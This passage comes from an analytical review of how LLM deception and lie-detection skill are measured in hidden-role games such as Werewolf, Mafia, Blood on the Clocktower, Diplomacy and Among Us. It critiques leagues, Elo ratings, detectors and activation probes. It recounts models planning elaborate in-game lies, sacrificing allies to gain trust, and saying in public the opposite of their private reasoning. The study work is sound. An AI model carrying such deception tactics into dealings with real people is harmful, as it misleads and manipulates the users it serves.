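The experiment shows that communication can decide a game of Werewolf, but it helped the villagers, who had true information to share, and hurt the werewolves, who have to deceive. A model that often wins as a villager may therefore be good at reporting facts and acting on them rather than at manipulation.

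Players used talk differently in the experiment's other games. In Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, the hostile side's win rate rose from 59% to 70% when discussion was removed. The change was smaller than in Werewolf because votes and mission results still provide evidence. In Dead Last, three finalists share the prize only if they all propose the same split. They agreed in 40% of games with discussion and 2% without, so they used talk mainly to coordinate.

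Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, found that the format of the discussion matters too. In their Mafia games, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role. In all nine set-ups, the town identified the mafia better when players wrote their statements at the same time than when they played in silence. With 46 players, five of them mafia, the town won 70% of games with talk and 29% without. When players spoke one after another, the town did better than in silence in only three of the nine set-ups.

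Much of the early advantage came from mafia members not claiming to be citizens. In the first games, 91% of citizens' opening statements made this claim, compared with 30% of the mafia's, so leaving it out made a player suspect. When players spoke in turn, mafia members copied the claim. 2% made it if nobody before them had, compared with 39% if three players had. The change in format affected how well the town did, even though the model's ability to persuade had not changed.

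In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the style of messages but not their content. They replayed days from 30 Werewolf games with one player's statements rewritten in simpler or richer English, or with a different degree of politeness. In 4,335 replays, the other players' trust in the speaker did not change. Simpler or richer English changed votes about 4 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All the listeners were copies of one DeepSeek model, and people may be more sensitive to style. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, a model trained to rewrite statements to influence listeners did reduce the votes that volunteers cast against an agent.

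*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that how often and how long players talked had almost no relation to winning at Among Us, another hidden-role game. Crews won more often when their discussions led to successful ejections.

In bargaining, where the offers are numbers, removing the words seems to matter less. When *TERMS-Bench* (2026) turned off the other side's language for three models, their ranking stayed the same. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain deals, removing messages barely changed the average share that buyers received, but it shifted the results of some OpenAI models towards buyers and those of some Gemini models towards sellers.

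### Silence changes the game

One objection to these experiments is that removing talk changes the game itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how silent Diplomacy has its own strategies because players have to infer each other's intentions from moves. An early move into a neighbour's home centre, for example, can amount to a declaration of war. In silent Mafia, players can still see who voted for whom. Huang and Xiao found that without talk, the town side did worse in six of their nine set-ups than it would have by voting at random, perhaps because the mafia used the voting records to coordinate.

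Removing messages can also make cooperation break down. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes pairs of models in a repeated game where each could cooperate or defect. Without messages, one model returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. Messages let a model announce its next move and restore cooperation.

The objection is right that when GPT-5-mini's villages fall from 96% to 30%, the 66-point loss does not measure only GPT-5-mini's skill with words. The villagers also could no longer learn from the werewolves' statements, and they were playing an unfamiliar game.

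Careful design can remove some of these side effects. For example, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gave silent players the same task updates that talking players received through conversation. The Cicero self-play experiment did not silence everyone, and its random messages kept the format of a game with talking. In Werewolf, a single silent player would attract suspicion, so an experimenter could instead restrict one player to plain statements of its claims and votes while everyone else talked as usual.

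*More Victories, Less Cooperation* planned a test of this kind, in which Cicero would play people with its messages restricted mostly to moves. This would measure what the rest of its language adds against human opponents. But the test would include only five to ten games, too few to reliably distinguish Cicero's earlier win rate of 83% from one of 60%.

Although these experiments don't measure precisely how much talk contributes to winning, they undermine the forecaster's first claim, that a game result reflects skill with words. A high win rate can come from good tactics, from a seer's true report or from opponents who give themselves away. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* found that the same mixture of causes was a problem in training, where rewarding models only for winning did not reliably make them better players. When the researchers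 rewarded one model for identifying the werewolves from a transcript, its accuracy rose from about 46% to 65%. A forecast of persuasion or manipulation therefore needs to measure separately how a model's messages change what other players believe or do.

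## Leagues in which models play each other

Most of the evidence on how performance in these games changes over time comes from leagues in which models play only each other. A general-purpose language model needs only a harness to enter, with no special training. Organisers don't have to recruit human players, so they can run hundreds of games and add new models as they come out.

### Early benchmarks and the Foaster league

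The first results were poor. In AvalonBench, which Light and colleagues published in 2023, ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games when it played the loyal side in Avalon against programs that followed hand-written rules. A rule-following program in the same position won 38.2%. A year later, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen of Google Research had Gemini and GPT models play each other in Werewolf Arena, a tournament in which players bid for the next turn to speak. One weakness was that players had little to discuss on the first day, because nobody had yet voted or accused anyone.

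The developer Foaster built on that design for a Werewolf league in 2025. Players elect a mayor before the first night, so they have votes and speeches to argue about from the start. One model plays both werewolves and another plays the four villagers, who include a seer and a witch. The witch has one potion that saves the werewolves' victim and another that kills a player. Each day has three rounds of debate, and before speaking a player chooses whether to attack someone, answer an attack or analyse the game.

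Seven models entered at first. Foaster reports that each pair played ten matches, for a total of 210, while The Decoder, a technology news site, reports ten games per role for each pair, which would make 420. GPT-5 led clearly. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came last, although the organisers had chosen only models that already played reasonably well.

The league gives each model one Elo rating as a werewolf and another as a villager, and the werewolf ratings suggest that models can win without bold lying. Foaster describes Grok 4, rated 1134, as a combative player that tries to control the debate, and Grok 4 Fast, rated 1242, as a quiet player that waits for the villagers to make mistakes. Against the same village, that 108-point lead would nearly double the odds of winning. Kimi-K2 and a later version of it have almost the same rating, 1168 and 1172, but the first relied on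 audacious false claims and the second on sacrificing its partner to gain the village's trust. These profiles are interpretations of selected games, but they show how models can reach similar ratings through different kinds of deception.

### A Diplomacy ranking with fixed opponents

Diplomacy is harder to turn into a league because it has seven unequal seats and its results vary a lot from game to game. Duffy and colleagues dealt with this by testing every model as they tested o3 and Kimi-K2, in 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small. They ended a game in 1925 if nobody had won, and scored it as follows:

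score = last year survived + supply centres + years left on the clock after a win

A model eliminated in 1910 scores 1,910. One that survives to 1925 with ten centres scores 1,935, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 1,953 (1,925 + 18 + 10). In no-press games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, the equivalent of about three supply centres.

In full-press games, o3 and Kimi-K2 came top, and the smallest models, with 24 billion parameters, came last. Many of the models in between had overlapping margins of error. The scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. We would expect such a correlation if general capability accounts for a good part of success at Diplomacy, but the figure is rough because it comes from little more than a dozen models. The scores also partly reflect competence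 with the game's notation, since the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

Fixed opponents greatly help a forecaster, because a model released next year can play the same six copies of Devstral-Small and its score will be directly comparable with o3's. But the test may soon become too easy. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to encourage attack, Devstral-Small's own win rate as France rose from 30% to 90%. A much better model could hardly win more often, though it could still score higher by winning earlier. The ranking also rewards skill at dealing with one small model, which may be easier to persuade than a person or a stronger model.

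### Game Arena and SocialGym

By early 2026, Werewolf was on Game Arena, a large public platform that Google DeepMind set up with the data science competition site Kaggle. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the leaderboard of 22 January 2026. Kelly attributes their success to skills such as noticing when players' votes contradict their claims and using this to build agreement among the villagers. These skills mostly involve detecting and reporting lies.

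The same two models also led Game Arena's chess leaderboard. Chess has no hidden information or conversation, so this is another sign that much of what a Werewolf ranking measures is general capability. Two models from one developer are too few to confirm this, and comparing the full chess and Werewolf rankings would be more informative.

He, Zhou and Sap's SocialGym experiment rated models at Werewolf with and without discussion. The ratings spanned 725 Elo points with discussion and about a third of that without it. The same models played both versions, so the size of a rating gap depends heavily on the rules of the game as well as on the players.

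### Blood on the Clocktower

The largest reported improvement comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a game that alternates between night and day like Werewolf but has many more special powers. A Demon leads the evil team and kills a player each night, with help from one or more Minions. The evil players know one another. The good players win by executing the Demon, and they vote each day on whom to execute.

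Unlike most Werewolf villagers, every Clocktower player has their own role, and many good roles supply clues. The Investigator gets a hint about who is evil. The Undertaker learns the true role of each player the village executes. The Fortune Teller picks two players each night and learns whether either is the Demon, but one player who isn't the Demon also shows up as one. A drunk or poisoned player may receive false information. The good team loses at once if it executes the Saint. Players can talk in private, and dead players can still join the discussion.

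Under these rules, an evil Clocktower player usually has to claim a good role and invent clues for it, while a werewolf can often get by with a denial. The clues must fit what several other players have learned and still fit the next day, when more information comes in. The good players have a harder job too, because a clue that contradicts the rest may come from a liar or from an honest player who is poisoned.

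The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes a league of 386 games that cost about $20,000 to build and run. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was the first leading model of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had the highest rating in the league, about 430 Elo points above Opus 4.6. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Astra would win about 92% of games between the two.

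This comparison mixes progress over time with differences between two companies. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of the league, also compares two OpenAI models. GPT-5.4, from March, was 580 points below Astra, so Astra would win about 97% of games between them. That puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models therefore improved by more than the 430-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Astra, but from a lower starting point, so an estimate of the pace of progress depends a good deal on which model the forecaster starts from.

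Patel takes the rise as evidence of better long-term coherence, coordination between agents and strategic reasoning. All three could help a model manipulate people. A model also needs them to manage a long software project with other agents, so gains in them don't show that persuasion in particular improved.

### The Demon and the Baron

One game that Patel recounts shows what the best models can do on the evil side. GPT-6 Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. Astra's Demon, a player called Harper, pretended to be the Investigator. Alex, one of the evil team's Minions, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies.

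Alex, the Baron, suggested in a private whisper that Harper accuse Alex. Alex reasoned that their team would lose little if the Baron died, and that an Undertaker, if the village had one, would confirm the accusation. Harper made the accusation and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker then learned that Alex had been the Baron and announced that Harper's information was genuine. Harper became the most trusted player, killed good players night after night, and won.

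The accusation against Alex and the Undertaker's report were both true, but Harper's claim to be the Investigator was false. The village accepted the claim because the accusation had proved correct. But the Demon also knows who the Minions are, so a correct accusation is good evidence of an honest Investigator only if evil players rarely expose each other.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this. Suppose the village at first thinks there is a 70% chance that Harper is honest, and suppose an honest Investigator's accusation always proves correct. If evil players in Harper's position would sacrifice a Minion in 10% of games, the Undertaker's report should raise the chance that Harper is honest to

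0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

If werewolves would make this sacrifice in half of all games, the chance should rise to only 82%. So a village that thinks such sacrifices are rare is easy to fool with one. People who played together every week would probably come to expect them.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One Minion could take over as Demon if the Demon died. When the village turned on the Demon, this Minion joined in and argued that if the game continued after the execution, the player claiming to be the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. That player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint would make evil win. The Saint still agreed that the deal was fair.

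In both games, the evil players planned a lie around evidence that did not exist yet. They were much more capable than the early Werewolf agents that accused players of silence before those players had a turn to speak. But two striking games can't show how often models manage such plans, and highlights picked from hundreds of games will be the cleverest ones.

The players on each team were also copies of one model. This avoids having to divide credit among teammates, but copies tend to reason alike. That may have made it easy for Alex and Harper to agree on a plan, and if one copy of Opus 5.5 found Harper's story convincing, the others probably would too. A mixed group of people might include a sceptic who asked why the Demon couldn't have made the same accusation.

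### Deceiving and detecting

As in Werewolf, a single Clocktower rating combines skill at deceiving with skill at detecting deception. According to Blanco, OpenAI's advantage in Patel's league came from the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level. If this is right, much of Astra's lead over its rivals reflects resistance to manipulation. That resistance would be useful in a chatbot that has to deal with swindlers, but the lead would be little evidence of how dangerous Astra could be as a swindler itself. Because the comparison is between companies, it doesn't show how much better both companies' models became at deceiving between February and September.

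A separate Clocktower league reports results for each side. In May 2026 Clocktower Radio had ratings for 27 entries from 1,560 eight-player games. Some models appear more than once with different reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. The average rating is 1500. These are seven of the entries, with 95% margins of error for the ratings:

| Entry | Rating | Games won as good | Games won as evil |
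|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 ± 77 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 (Low) | 1681 ± 53 | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 ± 70 | 66% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1529 ± 55 | 63% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1218 ± 93 | 13% | 37% |

The good side won 60% of all games, so a model that wins half its games as evil is above average. MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the highest overall rating but only the sixth-highest win rate as evil. DeepSeek V3.2 was third from the bottom overall, but its win rate as evil matched that of the model in twelfth place. The overall ranking was therefore a poor guide to how well these two models deceived.

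Rating gains between versions can also come from different sides of the game. Kimi's rating rose by 183 points between K2.5 and K2.6, mostly from better play as evil, where its win rate rose from 41% to 62%. DeepSeek's rating rose by 466 points between V3.2 and V4 Pro. Its win rate as evil rose from 37% to 63%, but its win rate as good rose far more, from 13% to 67%. A forecaster interested in manipulation would want only the win rates as evil, and the two models' gains there look similar.

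The two skills tend to go together. Across the 27 entries, the two win rates correlate at about 0.73, as one would expect if general capability helps on both sides. An overall rating is therefore a rough guide to performance as a deceiver when the models are far apart, but a poor one when they are close.

Foaster's separate ratings and Clocktower Radio's separate win rates largely solve this problem. But a werewolf rating still measures more than deception, because werewolves also decide whom to kill and how to vote. In SocialGym, the werewolves won more often when nobody could speak. A better measure would record how each message changed the other players' minds, and Foaster can record players' voting intentions before and after every daytime message.

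### The effect of the harness

Two models played in both Clocktower leagues, and the leagues ranked them in opposite orders. Patel and Blanco report figures that put Opus 4.6 about 150 points above GPT-5.4, while on Clocktower Radio GPT-5.4 was 64 points above Opus 4.6. The margin of error for the Clocktower Radio gap is about 88 points either way, so GPT-5.4's lead there could be due to chance, but a 150-point lead for Opus 4.6 falls well outside that margin. Patel's estimate has its own error, but chance may not account for the whole discrepancy. The harness and settings are obvious possible causes.

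Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes several choices that could favour some models over others. Once the record of a game passes a certain length, each model must compress it into a short-term memory of fixed size, then compress that further into a long-term memory at the end of each day. The league does this to imitate human forgetting, but it would also reduce the advantage of a model that is unusually good at tracking long transcripts. The models must also write out several possible explanations of the evidence before they act. All models performed significantly better when the league introduced this requirement.

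League ratings are relative, so they would not reflect an improvement that helped every model equally, though in practice changes rarely do. In Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models responded especially strongly to better prompts. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time with the original prompts and 24.1% with the improved ones.

Reasoning settings can matter as much as a new version of a model. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5 mini was rated 1386 at its medium setting and 1213 at its low one, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in Patel's league. More reasoning did not always help, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was rated 1317 at medium and 1410 at low. A progress chart that compares an old model at a low setting with a new one at a high setting will exaggerate the improvement, unless people would in practice run only the new model at the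 high setting.

Leagues partly address the problem by using one harness for all entrants and stating the settings, as Clocktower Radio does. This makes the comparison fair under that harness, but the ranking might not hold under another. An organiser could test this by playing the same pairs of models in two harnesses and publishing the gap between the models in each, which would roughly double the cost of a league of this kind.

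### Luck and the number of games

Some deals of the roles favour one side, so a model may win because it had the easier side. Clocktower Radio therefore plays each deal twice. The models swap teams for the second game, so each plays the easier side once. In ordinary play, the storyteller who runs the game is a person who uses judgement and can help whichever side is behind. Clocktower Radio instead uses a program that follows fixed rules and dice rolls.

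The league then calculates ratings with a method called Bradley-Terry, which converts rating gaps into chances of winning in the same way as Elo. Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Bradley-Terry instead uses all the results at once and chooses the ratings that make them most probable, so the order doesn't matter. When a new model joins, recalculating the ratings puts old and new models on the same scale.

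Neither step removes the error that comes from playing a limited number of games. Entries on Clocktower Radio played about 115 games each on average, and most ratings have a margin of error between 50 and 90 points. The top eight entries are within 71 points of one another, which is less than the margin of error for the difference between any two of them, so the ratings don't show which is best. The 531-point gap between first and last place is large enough to show that the top group is much better than the bottom one.

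Foaster's league is smaller. At the higher of the two reported counts, a model played ten games as a werewolf against each of six opponents. If it won half of them, its werewolf rating would have a margin of error of nearly 90 points, even if the villagers' ratings were known exactly. The 108-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast could therefore be due to chance, while GPT-5's clear lead is harder to attribute to chance.

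Lopsided results require even more games, because a very strong model's rating can depend on a handful of losses. In SocialGym, each model played about 27 games on each side, and the 96% win rate of GPT-5-mini's villages corresponds to 26 wins and one loss. A second loss in place of a win would have lowered the win rate to 93% and the odds of winning from 26:1 to 12.5:1, a drop equivalent to 127 Elo points.

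Errors of this size do not change the main result of Patel's league. If the ratings of Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra each had a margin of 70 points, like that of Opus 4.6 on Clocktower Radio, the gap between them would be between about 330 and 530 points, and Astra would win between 87% and 95% of games. Astra is clearly the better player, but the pace of improvement, which a forecast depends on, is known much less precisely. The league has published more games since the ones used for the ranking. Blanco counts 538 on its website, with every player's reasoning, so other researchers can check the lies as well as the results.

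### No common scale and no people

The rating gaps of 430 points in Patel's league, 531 on Clocktower Radio and 725 in SocialGym can't be compared directly, because each depends on the game, the harness and the models in the pool. If a game involves more luck, win rates move closer to 50% and the ratings are compressed, even if the players' skills don't change. Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard uses what Kelly's announcement calls an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of an Elo rating, which makes its figures even harder to compare with the others. Gemini 3 Flash ranked second there in January 2026 and thirteenth on Clocktower Radio in May, and the difference could come from the game, the newer competitors or the settings.

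Within a single league, organisers can solve the problem simply by keeping the old models playing. Patel could measure the improvement between February and September because Opus 4.6 and Astra were in the same pool. Duffy and colleagues' unchanging opponents serve the same purpose. To connect two leagues of the same game, organisers could enter several of the same models in both, with the same settings, and check whether the gaps between those models are the same in both leagues. The disagreement over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 suggests that the gaps might not currently match.

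None of these leagues rates human players, which is their most serious omission for a forecast about manipulating people. Astra's 92% is a prediction about games against copies of Opus 4.6, and results against machines can be a poor guide to results with people. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, o3 was much more successful with people than with a scripted bot.

An organiser could fix this by having teams of people play against some of the rated models and rating them together with the models. Judging by Clocktower Radio's margins, it would take something like a hundred games, each with several people, to place the human teams to within about 70 points. Their rating would also depend on whether the players were beginners or veterans. But the league could then estimate how often Astra deceives people at a game, as well as reporting that it is 430 points better than an earlier model.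 A later league could use the same models to see whether that figure for deceiving people was rising.

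## Lying and lie detection measured in game transcripts

A transcript lets researchers score what players said instead of who won. Some studies label each message as honest or deceptive, using the speaker's own account or an annotator's judgment. Others give the transcript to a detector, usually a language model, and count how often it correctly identifies the hidden players. A third group rates each model separately for deceiving and detecting, though most of these ratings still come from wins and losses.

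Speakers know best whether they meant to deceive, but researchers have to trust them to report it honestly. Researchers can run a detector without the players' help, on both human games and games between models, so it is the easiest way to compare models with people.

### Lies between human Diplomacy players

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, recruited Diplomacy players, from beginners to top-ranked, for 12 games that could last a month. The players wrote to each other through a bot, which delivered a message only after the sender had marked it as truthful or a lie. A lie meant saying something the sender knew to be false in order to deceive. Recipients then marked whether they believed the message. The player with the most successful lies in each game won $10. The games produced 17,289 messages.

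In the nine games with published totals, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages (4.5%) as lies. Recipients suspected 566 messages, but most of those suspicions were wrong. Their F1 score, which combines the share of lies they caught with the share of their suspicions that were right, was 22.5 out of 100. If people suspect about as many messages as there are lies, that score means they catch between a fifth and a quarter of the lies. The paper also reports that people spotted 88.3% of lies, but this must be the share of all messages they judged correctly. Someone who believed every message in the nine games would have been right 95.5% of the time.

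Lies are also hard to detect automatically because they are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and a detector catches 80% of the lies but also flags 10% of the true messages. It will flag 40 lies and 95 true messages, so most of the messages it flags will be true. *Should I Trust You?* found that a language model used as a detector flagged many true Diplomacy messages as deceptive.

These labels don't cover all deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that some top Diplomacy players deceive without ever saying anything untrue. The 4.5% rate also isn't a suitable baseline for Werewolf or Mafia, where the rules force some players to lie about their role.

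### Models and people at Mafia

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared how models and people play Mafia. They ran 35 games, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of which were mafia. The copies could send messages whenever they chose, as in a group chat. The human transcripts came from 28 games that an earlier project ran with paid online participants. GPT-4 Turbo, used as the detector, read each game up to the end of a given day, without seeing the roles of players who had been voted out, and named two suspects.

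| Detector's result | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafia members | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The samples are too small to support Kao and colleagues' inference that models are better than people at deceiving in conversation. The detector named at least one mafia member in 58 of 111 readings of model games and 51 of 87 readings of human games, and it read the same games up to four times, at the end of successive days. Even if every reading had been a separate game, the gap of 6.3 percentage points would be smaller than its standard error of 7.1. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take around 950 games of each kind.

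Part of the gap also comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. The detector beat guessing by 14.5 points in the model games and 18.3 in the human ones. The gap was widest on the first day, at 31% in the model games and 46% in the human ones. By the fourth day it had reversed, to 78% in the model games and 62.5% in the human ones, though only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

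The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. The models wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six. The models also sent more messages, so their games averaged roughly 29,500 words against 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the length did not impair the detector, because its accuracy rose as it was given more days of the transcript. But later days also reveal who died at night, and those players can't be mafia. In a ten-player game, ruling out three victims raises the chance of naming at least one mafia member by guessing from 38% to 52%. The detector's accuracy could therefore rise with each day even if the length did impair it.

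A detector may perform differently on text written by models than on text written by people. All ten players in a model game were copies of GPT-4o, so mafia and bystanders wrote in the same style, whereas people's styles vary. The detector also relied on the other players' votes and accusations. If the model bystanders were bad at identifying the mafia, they gave the detector fewer clues, and its low accuracy would partly reflect their weakness rather than the mafia's skill.

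A fairer test would reduce both sets of transcripts to the same short list of claims, accusations and votes before running the detector. People could also read a sample of each set. The current results are compatible with GPT-4o hiding better than these people, about as well, or somewhat worse.

### Detecting a role without detecting a lie

Even an accurate lie detector may be detecting something other than lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Five language models had to judge from a single statement whether the speaker was a wolf or an ordinary villager. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

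Simpler text classifiers did better, separating the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy. But they also separated honest special roles, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy. Players in different roles have different things to talk about, so a classifier can tell them apart without detecting dishonesty. Cui and colleagues did not check whether individual statements were true, and they had no human games for comparison.

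Their search for verbal signs of the wolf's role shows that such signs can be fragile. Wolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more expressing uncertainty. Wolves also appeared to use more emotional language, but that difference almost vanished without the single word *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence").

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on lies that models wrote on request. The missions and votes in their 250 Avalon games were fixed in advance. Models then wrote the discussion, giving each player one of 37 tactics, such as a half-truth or a reverse accusation. After training, the small model Qwen3-8B did better on 25 new games of this kind than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games played by people, every trained version did better than the untrained model.

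This suggests that some of what a detector learns from artificial lies is useful with human ones. But the detector may have learned to use the mission results rather than the talk. In the corpus, GPT-5.4 reasoned about each game without knowing the roles, and by the end it identified both evil players 93.2% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was always far lower in Mafia, which has no mission results to narrow down the suspects. A detection score from one game therefore can't serve as a baseline for another.

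### Labels supplied by models

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. Each model privately recorded whether its own statement was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. They report that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns and that the other players' judgements were 52% accurate. When players called a statement deceptive, the speaker's own label agreed about 72% of the time. Players who made accusations at random would have been right almost as often, because speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive.

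The paper's figures also contradict one another. In the breakdown by role, werewolves labelled 76% of their statements deceptive, not 31%, and villagers labelled 71% of theirs. The models seem to have labelled ordinary caution as deception. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, but the breakdown covers only 324. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that omissions escape notice more easily than fabrications, but by their own figures players flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications. These results deserve little weight in a forecast.

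Another approach is to compare a model's messages with its private reasoning. In January 2026, four models played 162 games of So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which the winner must eventually betray an ally. In 107 cases, a model's private reasoning contradicted what it told the other players. For example, a model might offer a player an alliance while privately planning to betray them. But one of the four, GPT-OSS, never used the private channel, so this method could not detect any lies it told. Gemini 3 Flash often deceived other players without stating anything false. It offered to keep their chips in an "alliance bank" and later declared the bank closed.

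*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* used an outside annotator, Gemini, rather than relying on the speakers to label statements from 1,100 games of Among Us. In the game, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while impostors pose as crewmates and kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. Gemini classed 91.2% of deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. It agreed with human annotators on 86% of a sample of 50 statements. The number of deceptive statements of each kind did not reliably predict who won.

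Every player in those games was a copy of Llama 3.2, an old model by 2026. Newer models can win with bold lies, as the Demon did in Patel's Clocktower league when it based its whole game on a false claim to be the Investigator. Equivocation is also hard to label, because a vague remark from a player with nothing to report looks much like an evasive one.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) instead tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in the game *Among Us*. They trained it on honest and dishonest answers from outside the game. In the game, it ranked a deceptive output above an honest one at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the outputs, and its labels closely matched the impostor role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the probe may therefore have been recognising the role rather than deception.

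### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also rated 18 models in 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave each model a deception Elo based on its results as an impostor and a detection Elo based on its results as a crewmate. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others but similar detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

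The design could produce this pattern even if both skills improved equally. Each game used a random mix of models, so a strong crewmate was one of five on its side, while a strong impostor was one of two. The same skill would therefore affect results more for impostors and spread the deception ratings further apart. Impostors also win by moving and killing well, skills that don't involve talk.

In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), Costa and Vicente removed most of these complications with Mini-Mafia, a game for one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. The mafioso always kills a villager on the first night, and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote. The detective has to tell the truth convincingly, the mafioso has to deny it, and the remaining villager has to choose between them. Ten models played 14,000 games, and Costa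 and Vicente fitted the results with a formula:

log-odds of a mafia win = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing what they know, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. When d exceeds m by 1, the mafia wins 50% of games if v is 0, 27% if v is 1 and 12% if v is 2. When m exceeds d by 1 and v is 2, the mafia wins 88%. A villager with a high v therefore sides more firmly with whichever speaker is more convincing, rather than simply being better at spotting lies. The formula predicted results well for combinations of models that Costa and Vicente had left out when fitting it.

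The best detector, Grok 3 Mini, was right 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Larger models had no consistent advantage in any role. GPT-5 Mini was the best in the detective role, largely because it revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games. In 69.9% of games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed what it knew. Detectives also did 7.1 points better when they spoke last, a large effect for something unrelated to skill.

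### What the listeners believed

The ratings from Mini-Mafia and Among Us still come from votes or wins. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured beliefs directly in 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models. Before and after each meeting, every player estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. The measure of deception is

deceptive efficacy = crewmates' average suspicion of the impostor before the meeting − their average suspicion after it

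If suspicion rises from 30% to 41%, the impostor scores −0.11. When models played copies of themselves, all 21 models had negative average scores, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. Impostors typically left a meeting under more suspicion than they entered it. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

That conclusion goes too far, because crewmates also share true evidence in a meeting, so suspicion of the impostor should rise even if the impostor's lies slow it down. A comparison with impostors who stayed silent would show whether the lies helped. An average can also hide successes. The model that scored −0.005 had a standard deviation of 0.150 over 311 measurements, so suspicion must have fallen in many of them. Each model also played against copies of itself, so good detectors faced equally good detectors, which may explain why some of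 the strongest detectors scored worst as impostors.

Mirakhor's harness also made lying harder by checking players' claims about where they had been against the game's records, and it could alert listeners when it detected a lie. It supplied impostors with an alibi and a menu of three lies. The scores therefore reflect how well a model can deliver a ready-made lie to listeners who may have been warned about it, which is quite unlike most manipulation outside games.

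Mirakhor's results are more convincing as a criticism of win-based ratings. In games between different models, crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with their detection skill, but impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy. The correlation for deception was even lower under two other rating methods. If the same is true of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, their deception Elo mostly measures something other than deception.

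The two studies also disagree about whether more advanced models are better at deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that frontier models stood out at deception, while Mirakhor found that larger open-weight models were better at detection but not at deception. In Mini-Mafia, neither skill improved steadily with model size. Blanco reports that OpenAI's advantage in Patel's league came from playing the good side, which is closer to Mirakhor's result.

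Win rates can't show whether models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception, because win rates also depend on the game's rules. In Mirakhor's games with four crewmates, impostors won 6.5% of the time when there was one and 54% when there were two, with the same models playing. To compare the two skills, a researcher would need to measure both against a common standard, most obviously human performance.

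### A series measured against people

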